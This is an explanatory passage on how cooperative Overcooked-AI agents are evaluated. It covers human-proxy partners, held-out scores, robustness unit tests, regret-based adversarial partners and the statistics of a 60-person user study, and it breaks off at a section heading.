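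If the ten averages have a standard deviation of 5, treating the clones as independent gives a standard error of 5/√10, or 1.6. The researcher would report 140 ± 1.6, although the true average is more than 12 standard errors away. Training a thousand clones would only give a more precise estimate of 140. With ten people chosen at random, the standard deviation would be 40 and the standard error 12.6, which is much larger but reflects the real uncertainty about people.

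One remedy is to train each clone on a different resample of the recordings. Ten times, the researcher draws eight pairs at random from the original eight, with repeats allowed, and trains a clone on them. A draw contains about five different pairs on average, so some clones will go clockwise more often than others. The spread of the agent's scores across the clones roughly shows how much the result depends on who was recorded. Resampling cannot represent kinds of players missing from all eight pairs, and clones trained on fewer different pairs may also play worse.

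### Four kinds of agent with H_Proxy

Carroll and colleagues paired four kinds of learned agent with H_Proxy in all five original kitchens:

- A self-play agent.
- A population-trained agent, from a group of three that trained with each other. After each round, a modified copy of the best agent replaced the worst.
- A clone-trained agent, which had practised with BC.
- BC itself, as an imitation agent that simply acts like a person.

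In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the clone-trained agent started with self-play and gradually switched to training with BC, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let the clone earn the reward alone and never learned to play well. In Cramped Room, the switch began after 500,000 timesteps and was complete after three million.

The researchers published the average rewards over 100 games of 400 timesteps as bar charts, without exact scores. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with their own kind but much worse with H_Proxy. The clone-trained agent did better with H_Proxy than either of them, and the imitation agent usually scored in between. The pattern was similar but weaker in the paper's user study.

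### What the reference scores show

Two reference scores make these results easier to interpret. One is the score of a self-play or population-trained agent with its own kind, which Carroll and colleagues describe as what the agent "expects" to achieve. The other is the "gold standard", the score with H_Proxy of an agent that trained with H_Proxy itself. Here is an invented set of scores in the order that Carroll and colleagues typically found:

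| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent with a copy of itself | 200 |
| Gold-standard agent with H_Proxy | 160 |
| Clone-trained agent with H_Proxy | 140 |
| Imitation agent with H_Proxy | 110 |
| Self-play agent with H_Proxy | 100 |

The self-play agent scores 100 points lower with H_Proxy than with itself. Of these, 40 are the difference between its score with itself and the gold standard. Even an agent trained for H_Proxy loses those points, because H_Proxy is a weaker player. The self-play agent loses the other 60 because it is poorly adapted to H_Proxy. Without the gold standard, a reader might attribute the whole drop to bad coordination or to a weak partner.

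The clone-trained agent recovers 40 of those 60 points. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to BC's inaccuracy as a model of H_Proxy. Some of it could also come from training, since reinforcement learning does not always find the best policy. The same problem can affect the self-play score. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, a team that included the human model scored higher than two self-play agents, so the self-play score is not a reliable upper limit.

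The imitation agent is a useful baseline because it acts like a person instead of trying to collaborate with one, though one of the conference reviewers of Carroll and colleagues called it inappropriate for the same reason, since collaboration was the goal. In the invented example, the gold standard scores 50 points more than the imitation agent, and that difference is the benefit of adapting to the partner instead of playing like it. The imitation agent also gives the other methods a low score to beat, and the self-play agents had trouble beating it.

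The gold standard is a ceiling because no agent can earn more with H_Proxy than a best response to H_Proxy. In practice the ceiling is approximate, since the researchers have to find that best response by training. Ranking the gold-standard agent with the others would be unfair because it practised with the test partner and could have learned that partner's quirks. Its score doesn't measure how well it would do with other partners.

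With several test partners, each has its own gold standard, and a single agent may not be able to reach them all. In the lever game, two players must pick the same one of ten levers. Suppose there are ten partners, each with a different lever that it always picks. An agent trained for one particular partner always scores with that partner, but an agent that doesn't know which partner it has can have only a one-in-ten chance of matching on its first try. An average score far below the average gold standard may therefore mean that the agent needs time to learn about its partner, not that it was poorly trained.

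*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts partners of different ability on the same scale by dividing the agent's score with each partner by the score of an approximate best response to that partner. If the best responses to two partners score 240 and 60, an agent that scores 60 with both gets 0.25 with the first and 1 with the second.

| | With the strong partner | With the weak partner | Average score | Average fraction of the best score |
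|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 200 | 20 | 110 | 0.58 |
| Agent Y | 170 | 50 | 110 | 0.77 |

The agents' average scores are equal, but X earns less than half of what is possible with the weak partner. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that existing methods fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw scores could easily have hidden this, because teams with stronger partners tend to earn more.

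Wang and colleagues combine the fractions into an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters. This limits the effect of extreme results, but an agent could fail completely with a quarter of the partners without lowering its score. They also recommend reporting 95% confidence intervals and the interquartile range. Neither shows how badly an agent does with its worst partners, so readers also need a list of the separate scores.

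### Planning with the wrong clone

Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that plan by search instead of learning from practice. One planner worked out the best plan for both players, took the first step, and planned again after seeing its partner's move. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than the self-play agents that used reinforcement learning. When paired with H_Proxy, it scored far below the gold standard, largely because its plans depended on the partner moving much faster than people do.

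A second planner used a clone to predict its partner's moves. It scored well when the clone was H_Proxy itself but far worse when the clone was BC, because it then kept getting stuck in loops with H_Proxy.

This result shows that knowing the exact partner can be far more useful than knowing a similar one, and that the value of an imperfect model depends on how the agent uses it. It does not show that BC is a worse model of people than the assumption that they play perfectly. Neither player acted randomly, so a single wrong prediction could leave the pair stuck for the rest of the game, and other recordings might have produced a different H_Proxy.

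The planners' scores are crude. The search was practical in only two kitchens. Its games lasted 100 timesteps, so the researchers multiplied the rewards by four to compare them with the 400-timestep games. Each soup therefore adds 80 points to a planner's reported score.

### Knowledge of people or experience of more situations

The clone-trained agent might have scored well with H_Proxy without learning anything specifically human. BC behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it produces a wider variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility, writing that perhaps "it doesn't matter whether BC models real humans or not". The clone-trained agent had also trained in self-play first, which would have added to the variety.

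Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely for two reasons. Training in a population should also prepare an agent for more situations, yet the population-trained agents had the same trouble with H_Proxy. The joint planner can work out a move in any situation, yet it also did badly with H_Proxy. The population evidence is weak because the population had only three agents, all with the same network design and trained together. The planner is better evidence, since it failed because it had the wrong expectation about its partner, not because it lacked experience. But its failure does not show how a learning agent would do with more varied practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost reward.

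A direct check would be to train an agent with a partner that is as random as BC but has no human habits. One reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues mentions that Carroll and colleagues ran a comparison with a "noisy optimality condition" in response to the reviews. This sounds close to that check, but the reviewer does not give the result.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) studied the same question with agents that had never seen human data. It begins with a toy game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. This lights a numbered bulb, and Bob can work out which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even. Bob could work with any Alice by following that rule, but after self-play he recognizes only the bulbs that his own Alice uses, and he fails with others. If he instead trains with an Alice who presses buttons at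 random, he gets a perfect score with every Alice. She is the best training partner in this game, even though she plays like none of the others, because she shows him every bulb.

They then trained two groups of ten agents in Overcooked for the same number of timesteps. One group used ordinary self-play. For the other, the researchers repeatedly had all ten agents play with each other and saved every tenth situation. Each agent in this group still trained only with itself, but it started its games from randomly chosen saved situations.

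| Layout | Ordinary: self-play score | Ordinary: cross-play score | Varied starts: self-play score | Varied starts: cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the three kitchens where ordinary agents had trouble working with each other, varied starts raised the cross-play score considerably. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failed pairings in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions, and that the original game is unsuitable for benchmarking coordination with new partners. The gap shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring, so their description of it as nearly closed fits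 only the first.

The saved situations also came from games with the agents that served as test partners, so the agents being tested had practised in situations those partners would create. This is reasonable in an experiment about the cause of failure, but a more general variety of situations might help less.

In the harder kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, players see only part of the kitchen, and some information about the recipe may be visible to just one of them. Agents trained from varied starting points still averaged below zero in cross-play in four of the six new layouts, where wrong deliveries can lose points. Practising alone from more starting points prepared them better for unfamiliar situations, but it did not teach them to understand what their partner was trying to communicate, which these kitchens required.

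None of these experiments used H_Proxy, so they do not show how much of the clone-trained agent's lead came from wider experience. The results in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages suggest that self-play agents there are too similar to answer this question. They worked almost perfectly with each other, whereas the 2019 self-play agents had trouble with H_Proxy. In Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, if none of the saved self-play games used the neglected second pot, situations from those games would not prepare an agent for people who use it.

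Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many kitchen layouts as another test. Zhang and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues (2025) did this with self-play and found that the agent could work well with people. But training in varied surroundings does not always prevent private conventions. Zhang and colleagues also used a simple task in which two players score by going to the same one of two goals. When tested with new goal locations and new partners, agents trained in self-play across many locations scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied group of partners. Neither group had seen human data, so the second group's advantage came from its experience with different partners.

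To separate the two explanations in the original kitchens, researchers could pair the same H_Proxy with a clone-trained agent, an ordinary self-play agent and a self-play agent trained from varied starts. The varied starts should come from agents that take no part in the test. If the self-play agent trained from varied starts matched the clone-trained agent, human data would not be needed to explain the clone-trained agent's score. If the clone-trained agent still scored higher, that would be better evidence that it had learned something about how people play, although it could still have learned habits that only clones share.

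## Why the held-out score is a baseline and not a robustness test

An agent's score with held-out partners measures how well it does in ordinary games. Knott and colleagues wanted to measure robustness, by which they meant acceptable behaviour in unusual situations and with unusual partners, including those missing from the data. They designed unit tests for this, each of which puts the agent in a situation with one clearly right response. They also measured each agent's validation reward with ten held-out clones and ten theory-of-mind (ToM) planners, but they state that they did not intend this reward to show how robust an agent is. They used it as a baseline to check whether the unit tests provided information that the reward did not.

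### What the average leaves out

Held-out partners are new to the agent but seldom unusual. The training and test clones imitate people recruited through the same website and playing in the same kitchens. If half of the 28 to 31 two-player games in each kitchen went to the test clones, they imitate about 30 people at most. Suppose that one person in 50 plays in a way that confuses the agent. The chance that none of the 30 does is 0.98³⁰, about 55%. Even if one of them does, a clone that learns from everybody's games will rarely play like that person.

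The ToM planners can behave in ways that aren't in the recordings, but only in ways that their designers thought of. For example, none of their ten settings produces a player who leaves the keyboard halfway through a game. In an ordinary test game, an unusual situation arises only if the two players happen to create it. If an agent freezes when it sees three forgotten dishes on a counter, evaluators won't find out unless that situation occurs during a test.

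Even when a failure does occur in the test, the average may hide it. Take two agents, each tested with 20 partners:

| | Score with 19 partners | Score with the last partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Uneven agent | 84.2 | 0 | 80 |

The agents have the same validation reward, although one of them is useless to one partner in 20. Publishing the 20 scores separately would reveal this failure, but not one that occurs occasionally with every partner. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A tester would need roughly 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if one of the 100 episodes ended with zero points instead of 80, the average would fall by only 0.8. With a standard deviation of 40 points between games, the standard error of that average is 4, so the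 drop would be too small to notice.

After release, the same failure is almost certain to occur, because an agent that plays 100,000 games will fail in about 100 of them. In Overcooked, this means the team delivers fewer soups, but as Knott and colleagues point out, the consequences elsewhere depend on how badly the agent fails and what it is used for.

People also change their behavior once they work with an agent. Someone who notices that the agent always fetches onions may stop fetching them, and the agent then faces behavior that does not appear in the recordings. The distribution of partners the agent will face therefore does not exist until the agent is in use, so held-out partners cannot be a sample from it.

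Testing with real people does not remove the difficulty. Knott and colleagues tried to measure robustness this way in preliminary experiments, but people differed so much that the researchers could learn little without an enormous number of participants. If only one user in 1,000 behaves in a certain way, a study with 60 people, the number that Carroll and colleagues recruited, has a 94% chance of including no such user.

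### Writing tests for unusual situations

Software engineers have a similar problem. A faulty program can give the right output for nearly every input and fail on a few, so programmers write down the inputs most likely to cause trouble, together with the output they expect. Knott and colleagues did this for Overcooked-AI in four steps:

1. Think of kinds of unusual situation. The counters might be full of objects, or the partner might be an expert, a beginner, or someone who has stopped playing.
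2. Turn each into one or two specific situations in which a person with time to think would find the right response obvious, and set a time limit.
3. Make several versions with the players and objects in slightly different places. A learned agent may pass one version and fail another because of a detail that should not matter.
4. Train some agents, watch them play, and play with them in odd ways to find more weaknesses to test.

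The tests fall into three groups. In a state robustness test, the right response is the same whatever kind of player the partner is. For example, the partner is already holding a dish and the left-hand pot needs an onion, so the agent should fetch an onion. In an agent robustness test, the right response depends on the partner's behaviour, but the agent can respond correctly without knowing what happened earlier. For example, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is carrying, and the agent has to get out of its way. In a test of agent robustness with memory, the agent must take account of what happened earlier. For example, if the partner has left the keyboard, the agent should deliver the soup itself, but it cannot tell from the current state alone whether the partner has left or has only paused for a moment.

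| Group | Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Play normally |
| State | The counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Play normally |
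| Agent | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Agent | Both players hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| Agent | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Agent with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| Agent with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

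Knott and colleagues ran 50 rollouts (short test games) and used the average proportion of successes as the score. Fifty can be enough because each rollout starts in the difficult situation. If a situation arises in one ordinary game in 500 and the agent fails half the time when it does, the agent fails in one ordinary game in 1,000, so 100 such games would probably include no failures. But 50 rollouts that start in that situation would include about 25.

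Of the four kitchens designed for the main experiments, Bottleneck has a narrow corridor. Room is a large open space where play is fairly easy. In Center Objects, the quickest route for carrying things runs through the middle, where there is usually space for only one player. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, but players have to go around them to get to everything else.

### When the tests and the reward gave different answers

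Knott and colleagues compared several ways of training an agent, with five random seeds for each. The table gives the results averaged over the four kitchens.

| Change in training | Unit tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start games from recorded human situations (clone partners) | Better | About the same |
| Start games from recorded human situations (ToM partners) | Better | Lower |
| Use one ToM partner instead of one clone | Better on state tests, similar or worse on the others | About the same |
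| Use 20 clones instead of one | Better | Higher |
| Use a group of ToM partners instead of one | Mostly the same or worse | Mostly the same or lower |
| Use ten clones and ten ToM partners instead of 20 clones | About the same | Higher |

Validation reward and unit test results differ most clearly when training games start from recorded human situations. A developer who looked only at validation reward would reject this method as useless or harmful, but it improved results in nearly every category of unit test. A likely reason is that an agent usually stops exploring once it has found a good way to earn points, so it never learns what to do in states that its own strategy avoids, such as those with spare dishes lying around. Starting from human situations forces it to practise in these states. It seldom needs that practice in ordinary games, so its validation reward may not rise.

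With the mixed population, a developer who relied on the reward would make the opposite mistake. The agent may have earned the higher reward mostly because it had practised with the types of partner in the test group.

Training with 20 clones improved the agent's results on both measurements. Knott and colleagues expected some agreement between the two, since any change that makes an agent better at the game in general should help with both. They also expected training with a varied group of ToM planners to help, and were surprised when it did not. They suggest that the planners differed so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them with the amount of training it had. Larger groups, though, produced somewhat better agents on every measurement, up to the largest they tried, 500 planners.

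In a preliminary experiment in Counter Circuit, they also trained 20 agents, each with a different ToM partner. The agents that did best on the unit tests were often not those with the highest validation reward.

The evidence that the two measurements differ is stronger than the evidence for any particular training method. Some individual results differ from the averages. In Center Pots, for example, starting from recorded situations made agents trained with a ToM partner worse at the agent robustness tests. Knott and colleagues describe their conclusions about training methods as preliminary. They also call the tests and the reward relatively uncorrelated, but they base this on comparing bar charts and report no correlation coefficient.

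### The partners' own scores

Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on the partner models themselves. They used the best clone in each kitchen and the ToM planner with the settings that best fitted the recordings.

| | State tests | Agent tests | Agent tests with memory | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 71.8 |
| ToM partner | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 77.7 |

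The planner earned only 8% more reward than the clone but passed almost four times as many state tests. The clone looks nearly as capable in ordinary games because it spends most of its time in situations like those in its training recordings, but it usually fails in other situations.

These results also affect how far the validation reward can be trusted, since half of the test partners were clones. When a clone fails in an unfamiliar situation, the pair loses points even if the agent does everything right, whereas a person might have continued without difficulty. The held-out score is therefore least reliable in the situations that matter for robustness.

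Knott and colleagues do not report giving the unit tests to human players, so it is unknown how badly the clones compare with people. The researchers designed the tests so that the right response would be obvious to someone with time to plan, but a person playing in real time might still miss the time limit in some of them.

### How much the unit tests can establish

The tests also have weaknesses. Their designers chose them by hand, and the average score ignores how often each situation arises and how much harm a failure would do, so a score of 65% does not mean that an agent has a 65% chance of coping with the next unusual event. The designers also found some of the tests by probing agents they had trained themselves, so the suite may concentrate on those agents' faults. A newer agent with different faults could score higher without being more robust.

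Knott and colleagues left out situations in which the right response was unclear. If the partner in the onion test were holding nothing, for example, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on what the partner preferred. They found few such cases and had enough tests without them. But coordination is often difficult because there are several good responses and the partners have to choose matching ones, as when two robots must swerve to avoid each other. A suite in which every test has one right answer does not test this difficulty. Knott and colleagues suggest that future tests could accept any reasonable response, though a response that is reasonable in general may still be wrong for the partner in that game.

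The team checked the suite by running the tests on the ToM planner, set to be as capable as possible. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the agent tests and 75% of the agent tests with memory, well above the rates for agents trained by reinforcement learning. This shows that a sensible program can pass most of the tests. It is weaker evidence that the tests measure the right thing, because the team designed both the planner and the tests with the same idea of sensible play.

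The planner passed 75% of the tests that were supposed to require memory of a partner, yet it has no such memory apart from a rule for getting unstuck. A cook who does every urgent job will take over from an absent partner without noticing that the partner has gone. Passing these tests therefore does not show that an agent remembers anything.

The suite is also public, so a developer could train an agent in the ten kinds of situation and get a high score that is little evidence of how the agent would perform in an eleventh. A developer can overfit to a published test partner in the same way. Knott and colleagues accept that even a perfect score would not prove robustness, and expect other researchers to add tests as they discover new failures.

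Low scores on the test suite are more informative than high ones, because the tests are simple and an agent that fails many of them has a real problem, whatever the suite leaves out. None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained scored above 65%. The validation reward is still necessary, because an agent could handle every unusual situation correctly but be too slow to deliver much soup.

### Why an unrestricted adversary does not help

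Researchers could train a program to find difficult partners rather than rely on designers to think of them. In a competitive game, an adversary trained to minimize the agent's score finds weaknesses that a real opponent could exploit. In a shared-reward game, an unrestricted adversary can lower the score without finding a weakness in the agent. Knott and colleagues point out that in many kitchens it could stand in front of the serving area for the whole game. Any agent would then score zero, so researchers would learn nothing about the one they were testing.

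Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use the term self-sabotage for an adversary acting against its own interest in the underlying game. In their example, the agent chooses A or B. The adversary has an action E that gives both players −1 whatever the agent does, so an unrestricted adversary always chooses E and the agent has nothing to learn. They propose requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out E, which is never a best response. If the agent always plays A, the worst partner it can now meet plays D, which is the right reply to B. This exposes a real weakness, which the agent can correct by playing B more often. An agent that plays A and B equally often averages at least 0.5 with every partner the rule allows.

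To apply the rule, the method trains each adversary only to earn as much reward as it can with a second program, called a manipulator. The manipulator plays so that the adversary, in learning to cooperate with it, picks up habits that cause trouble for the agent under test. One version of the method looks for faults in an already trained agent. Another looks for partners with whom this agent does badly but a different agent does well, which makes it easier to attribute the failure to the agent under test.

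Taken literally, the rule has a gap. If one player blocks the serving area for the whole game, the score is zero whatever the other player does, so every policy is a best response to that player, even one that also blocks the serving area. Requiring that someone be able to earn a reasonable score with the partner closes this gap.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (*ROTATE*, 2025) use a requirement of this kind when they create training partners. They call a partner competent if it earns at least a chosen score with its best response, and they look for competent partners that give the agent high regret. Regret is B − G, where B is the partner's score with its best response and G is its score with the agent. Regret is high only when another agent could have done much better with the same partner.

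Regret alone does not guarantee competence, so they also reward the partner for a high B. The partner then maximizes

(B − G) + λB,

where λ sets the importance of competence. A partner with the highest possible B, written B_max, would get at least λB_max, because regret is never negative. The partner that maximizes the formula must do at least as well, so (1 + λ)B − G ≥ λB_max. If G_min is the lowest score that any partner could get with the agent, it follows that

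B ≥ (λB_max + G_min)/(λ + 1).

Suppose B_max is 200 points and G_min is zero. The partner can then earn at least 100 points with its best response when λ = 1, and at least 160 when λ = 4.

This guarantee applies only from the start of the game. A partner could cooperate perfectly with its best response but become useless as soon as the agent does something the best response never would. Wang, Nativi and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow corridor that stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot counts as competent because its best response keeps its distance, but nobody can finish a dish once the robot has stopped. They therefore also reward competence in the situations that the partner reaches with the agent.

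The test was a five-round game in which two players earn a point for matching heads or tails, and either can choose "sabotage", which deducts a point and ends the game. Partners trained only to cause high regret almost always chose sabotage in more than a third of the possible situations. Adding a reward for competence from the start of the game reduced this, but at λ = 5 the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21. Partners trained with the full method almost never chose it.

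### Harder partners in 2025 and 2026

ROTATE generates partners for training. To test the resulting agents, Wang, Nativi and colleagues built a separate set of nine to 13 partners for each task. Some came from ordinary reinforcement learning with different seeds and rewards, some came from a method that looks for partners who need different responses, and the rest were hand-written programs. Each agent played 64 episodes with every partner. The researchers published each agent's average score, along with its score with its worst partner as a fraction of what an approximate best response could earn. They also tested the agents with a behaviour-cloned human proxy. The table compares their method with three others in Coordination Ring.

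| Training method | Average return | Worst partner (fraction of best) | Human proxy (fraction of its self-play score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 115.5 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| CoMeDi | 111.6 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| PAIRED | 101.6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| COLE | 101.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

PAIRED and COLE have the same average return, but COLE does much worse with its worst partner. COLE does as well as ROTATE with the human proxy, within the uncertainty, but its worst-partner score is only about half of ROTATE's. Testing with the human proxy alone would not have revealed that difference.

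Publishing the worst score exposes an agent that fails with one partner, which the average can hide. It does not reveal rare failures, because each partner's score is still an average over episodes. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 94% chance of not appearing in 64. The set also consists of competent partners by design. Someone who has left the keyboard would count as competent only in kitchens where one cook can score enough alone, which is impossible in Forced Coordination.

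Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, made the test partners as different as possible from the training partners. The training partners all learned by reinforcement learning, and the test partners are all hand-written programs of four types. The agents are sequence models, which should adapt to a partner by using the record of their games together, without any further training. The game is OvercookedV2, in which players see only part of the kitchen. These are the results in one layout for Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a model on records of other agents learning to play, and for an agent that acts at random:

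| Type of test partner | Algorithm Distillation | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware (least able to work alone) | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Territory | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| Assembly line | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Utility-greedy (most able to work alone) | 40.0 | 35.2 |
| Average | 12.5 | 7.7 |

The most capable type of partner accounts for about four-fifths of the trained agent's total score. That partner delivers soup with almost no help, since even a random agent paired with it scores 35.2 points. The trained agent earns nothing with two of the four types, so a reader who saw only its average of 12.5 might wrongly conclude that it collaborates a little with everyone.

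Each agent played 100 episodes with a partner, but the trained agents hardly improved. In another layout, the trained agents scored below zero on average, while the random agent scored zero. Jing and colleagues also tested the agents in two unfamiliar kitchens, where the random agent averaged 8.0 and the agents trained with the two main methods averaged 2.6 and 6.9.

This benchmark addresses the problem of test partners resembling training partners better than a second group of clones can. Its results are a clear warning about these methods, but agents that barely beat random play are hard to rank. The partners also follow fixed policies, so the benchmark does not cover people who adapt to the agent.

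*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) tests with partners that do respond. It uses three small games in which a pair can settle on any of several conventions, some worth more than others. In one group of test partners, each follows a single convention. Another group learned to adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The third group is hand-written adaptive programs, such as a matching-game player that copies its partner's last choice only if it knows that choice.

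They trained their own agent with both fixed and adaptive partners, so it learned to try for a better convention before accepting the partner's. In the matching game with unequal rewards, it keeps trying for three to six steps with a partner who will not change, whereas most other agents accept the partner's convention after one to three. This slightly lowers its score with fixed partners, where it averaged 36.6% of the maximum, compared with 37.4% for an agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues. With the adaptive partners that learned their conventions, it averaged 52.6% and the other agent 24.0%. A test set of only fixed partners would therefore have favoured the agent that does worse with users who can adapt.

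Most held-out clones in Overcooked have no memory, so they are closer to the fixed partners. Sriraman and colleagues therefore cover part of what changes when people start using an agent, but only within a single episode and with a few known conventions. They use no human data, so their results don't show how many real partners are adaptive or how quickly people would give in.

None of these partner sets replaces the state robustness tests, which begin in situations that normal play rarely reaches. A tester could combine the two approaches by pairing the agent with a difficult partner in a game that starts with the counters full of dishes. But the right response would often no longer be obvious, so the tester would have to compare the agent's score with that of a best response instead of marking each test as passed or failed.

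## Whether the scores agree with results from real people

Researchers use held-out scores mainly to decide which of several agents is likely to work best with people. A partner model can serve this purpose if it ranks agents in roughly the same order as tests with real people would, even if it doesn't imitate a person perfectly. Most checks of partner models measure something other than this ranking, such as how often the model correctly predicts a person's next action. A model can do well on such a check and still rank agents wrongly, or the reverse.

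| Question | How to check it | How a model could pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict human actions? | Give it situations that people faced and compare its choices with theirs | It predicts common moves and misses rare ones that matter |
| Does it behave like people over a whole game? | Let it play, then compare its habits and scores with people's | It matches people's average score but makes different mistakes |
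| Does it rank agents as people would? | Have the same agents play with the model and with people | It ranks these agents correctly and the next ones wrongly |

A model can pass one check and fail another. Among the planners that Yang, Carroll and Dragan fitted to Overcooked recordings, the version that came closest to people's scores was the worst at predicting their individual actions. A model could also do badly on the first two checks and well on the third. A partner model so slow that every agent lost 30 points would be a poor imitation of a person but would still put the agents in the right order.

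### Predicting people who play with an agent

In their user study, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing with AI agents, then used the recordings to test how well several models predicted the people's actions. The test was hard for the clones, BC and H_Proxy, because they had learned only from people playing with other people. They still predicted people's actions fairly well, while agents trained by self-play or in a population predicted them badly.

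The published difference is smaller than the real one because the researchers raised every probability below 0.001 to 0.001. They did this because a model that gives a person's actual move a probability close to zero has a very large cross-entropy loss. The change limits the loss on any one action to 6.9. It mostly lowered the losses of the self-play and population-trained agents, which most often made confident but wrong predictions.

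Carroll and colleagues use these predictions to explain the agents' scores. A self-play agent acts as if its partner were a copy of itself, which is a bad model of a person. A clone-trained agent acts as if its partner were BC, which is a better model. But they say that BC predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted H_Proxy. Predicting people better than a self-play agent does is a low standard for a human proxy, and meeting it does not establish that the proxy ranks agents correctly.

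### The study with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 through Amazon Mechanical Turk for their user study. Each person played with only one kind of agent (self-play, population-trained or clone-trained), so each kind had about 20 human partners if the groups were equal. Everyone played in all five kitchens in the same order, and each game lasted 400 timesteps.

The clone-trained agent also came first with real people, as it had with H_Proxy. It scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the remaining two. An analysis of variance that allowed for the kitchen and the player's position found that the kind of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained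 agent (p < .01). In some cases, it and a human partner also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

These p-values are probably too small. The figure of 224 is close to the number of games, so the analysis treated each game as an independent observation, although only 60 people took part. A person who plays well in one kitchen will tend to play well in the next. If each person contributes m games and any two of their games have a correlation of r, the variance of an agent's average is

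1 + (m − 1)r

times as large as it would be with independent games. With about four games per person and an invented correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. Dividing F by 1.9 gives 3.4, and with 60 people the p-value would be about .04. The result would still favour the clone-trained agent, but less decisively.

The fixed order also makes the kitchens hard to compare. By the last kitchen, people had practised with their agent in four others, so differences between kitchens could be partly due to experience.

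### Games with uncooperative players

After reviewing the recordings by hand, Carroll and colleagues excluded from their main analysis 15 games with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the clone-trained agent. If everyone played each kitchen once, that is 41 of 300 games. Some were broken because the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these people, who knew they were playing with an AI, wanted to find out what would make it fail.

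They also repeated the analysis with the uncooperative players included. The clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained agent (p < .01), but its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold (p = .06). The overall effect of agent type was F(2, 250) = 4.10, which the paper reports as p < .01, but an F of that size corresponds to p ≈ .018.

Removing games with uncooperative people is reasonable if the aim is to compare agents as partners for people who are trying to cook. But the researchers chose which games to remove after the study, and they do not say whether they knew which agent was playing when they judged a person uncooperative. An irritating agent might also make people less cooperative, and removing those games would then hide one of its faults.

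H_Proxy has the same gap, because Carroll and colleagues removed very low-scoring games before training it. The comparison between H_Proxy and people therefore covers only people who were more or less cooperating.

### Why the lead was smaller with people

The clone-trained agent's lead was smaller in the user study than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that the lead shrank because people can adapt to a self-play agent's habits but H_Proxy cannot. People have less need to adapt to the clone-trained agent, so its score rises less.

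Another explanation is that BC resembles H_Proxy more than it resembles a person. The clone-trained agent would then lose some of its advantage with people because it had prepared for the wrong partner. In an invented example, both explanations reduce the lead from 40 points to 20:

| | Clone-trained agent | Self-play agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With H_Proxy | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| With people, if they adapt to self-play agents | 140 | 120 | 20 |
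| With people, if BC is a poor model of them | 120 | 100 | 20 |

The scores would distinguish the two cases only if people and H_Proxy played equally well. A better test would have people play in the same kitchen with the same agent several times. If they adapt, their scores should rise, and rise faster with the self-play agent. The 2019 participants kept the same agent but moved to a new kitchen each time, so their games don't clearly show whether they adapted. The agents in the published simulations also differed slightly from the ones people had played with.

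If people do adapt, scores with held-out clones are too low for agents whose habits are odd but easy to learn. The simulated scores would then exaggerate how much worse self-play is than training with clones, although the clone-trained agent still did better with people overall.

The clone-trained agent did less well in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens, where BC was a very poor model of people. Carroll and colleagues speculate that the poor model hurt the agent's performance by giving it wrong expectations of its partner. H_Proxy was made by the same method from a similar amount of data, so its scores are probably least reliable in those two kitchens.

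### Five methods from different papers

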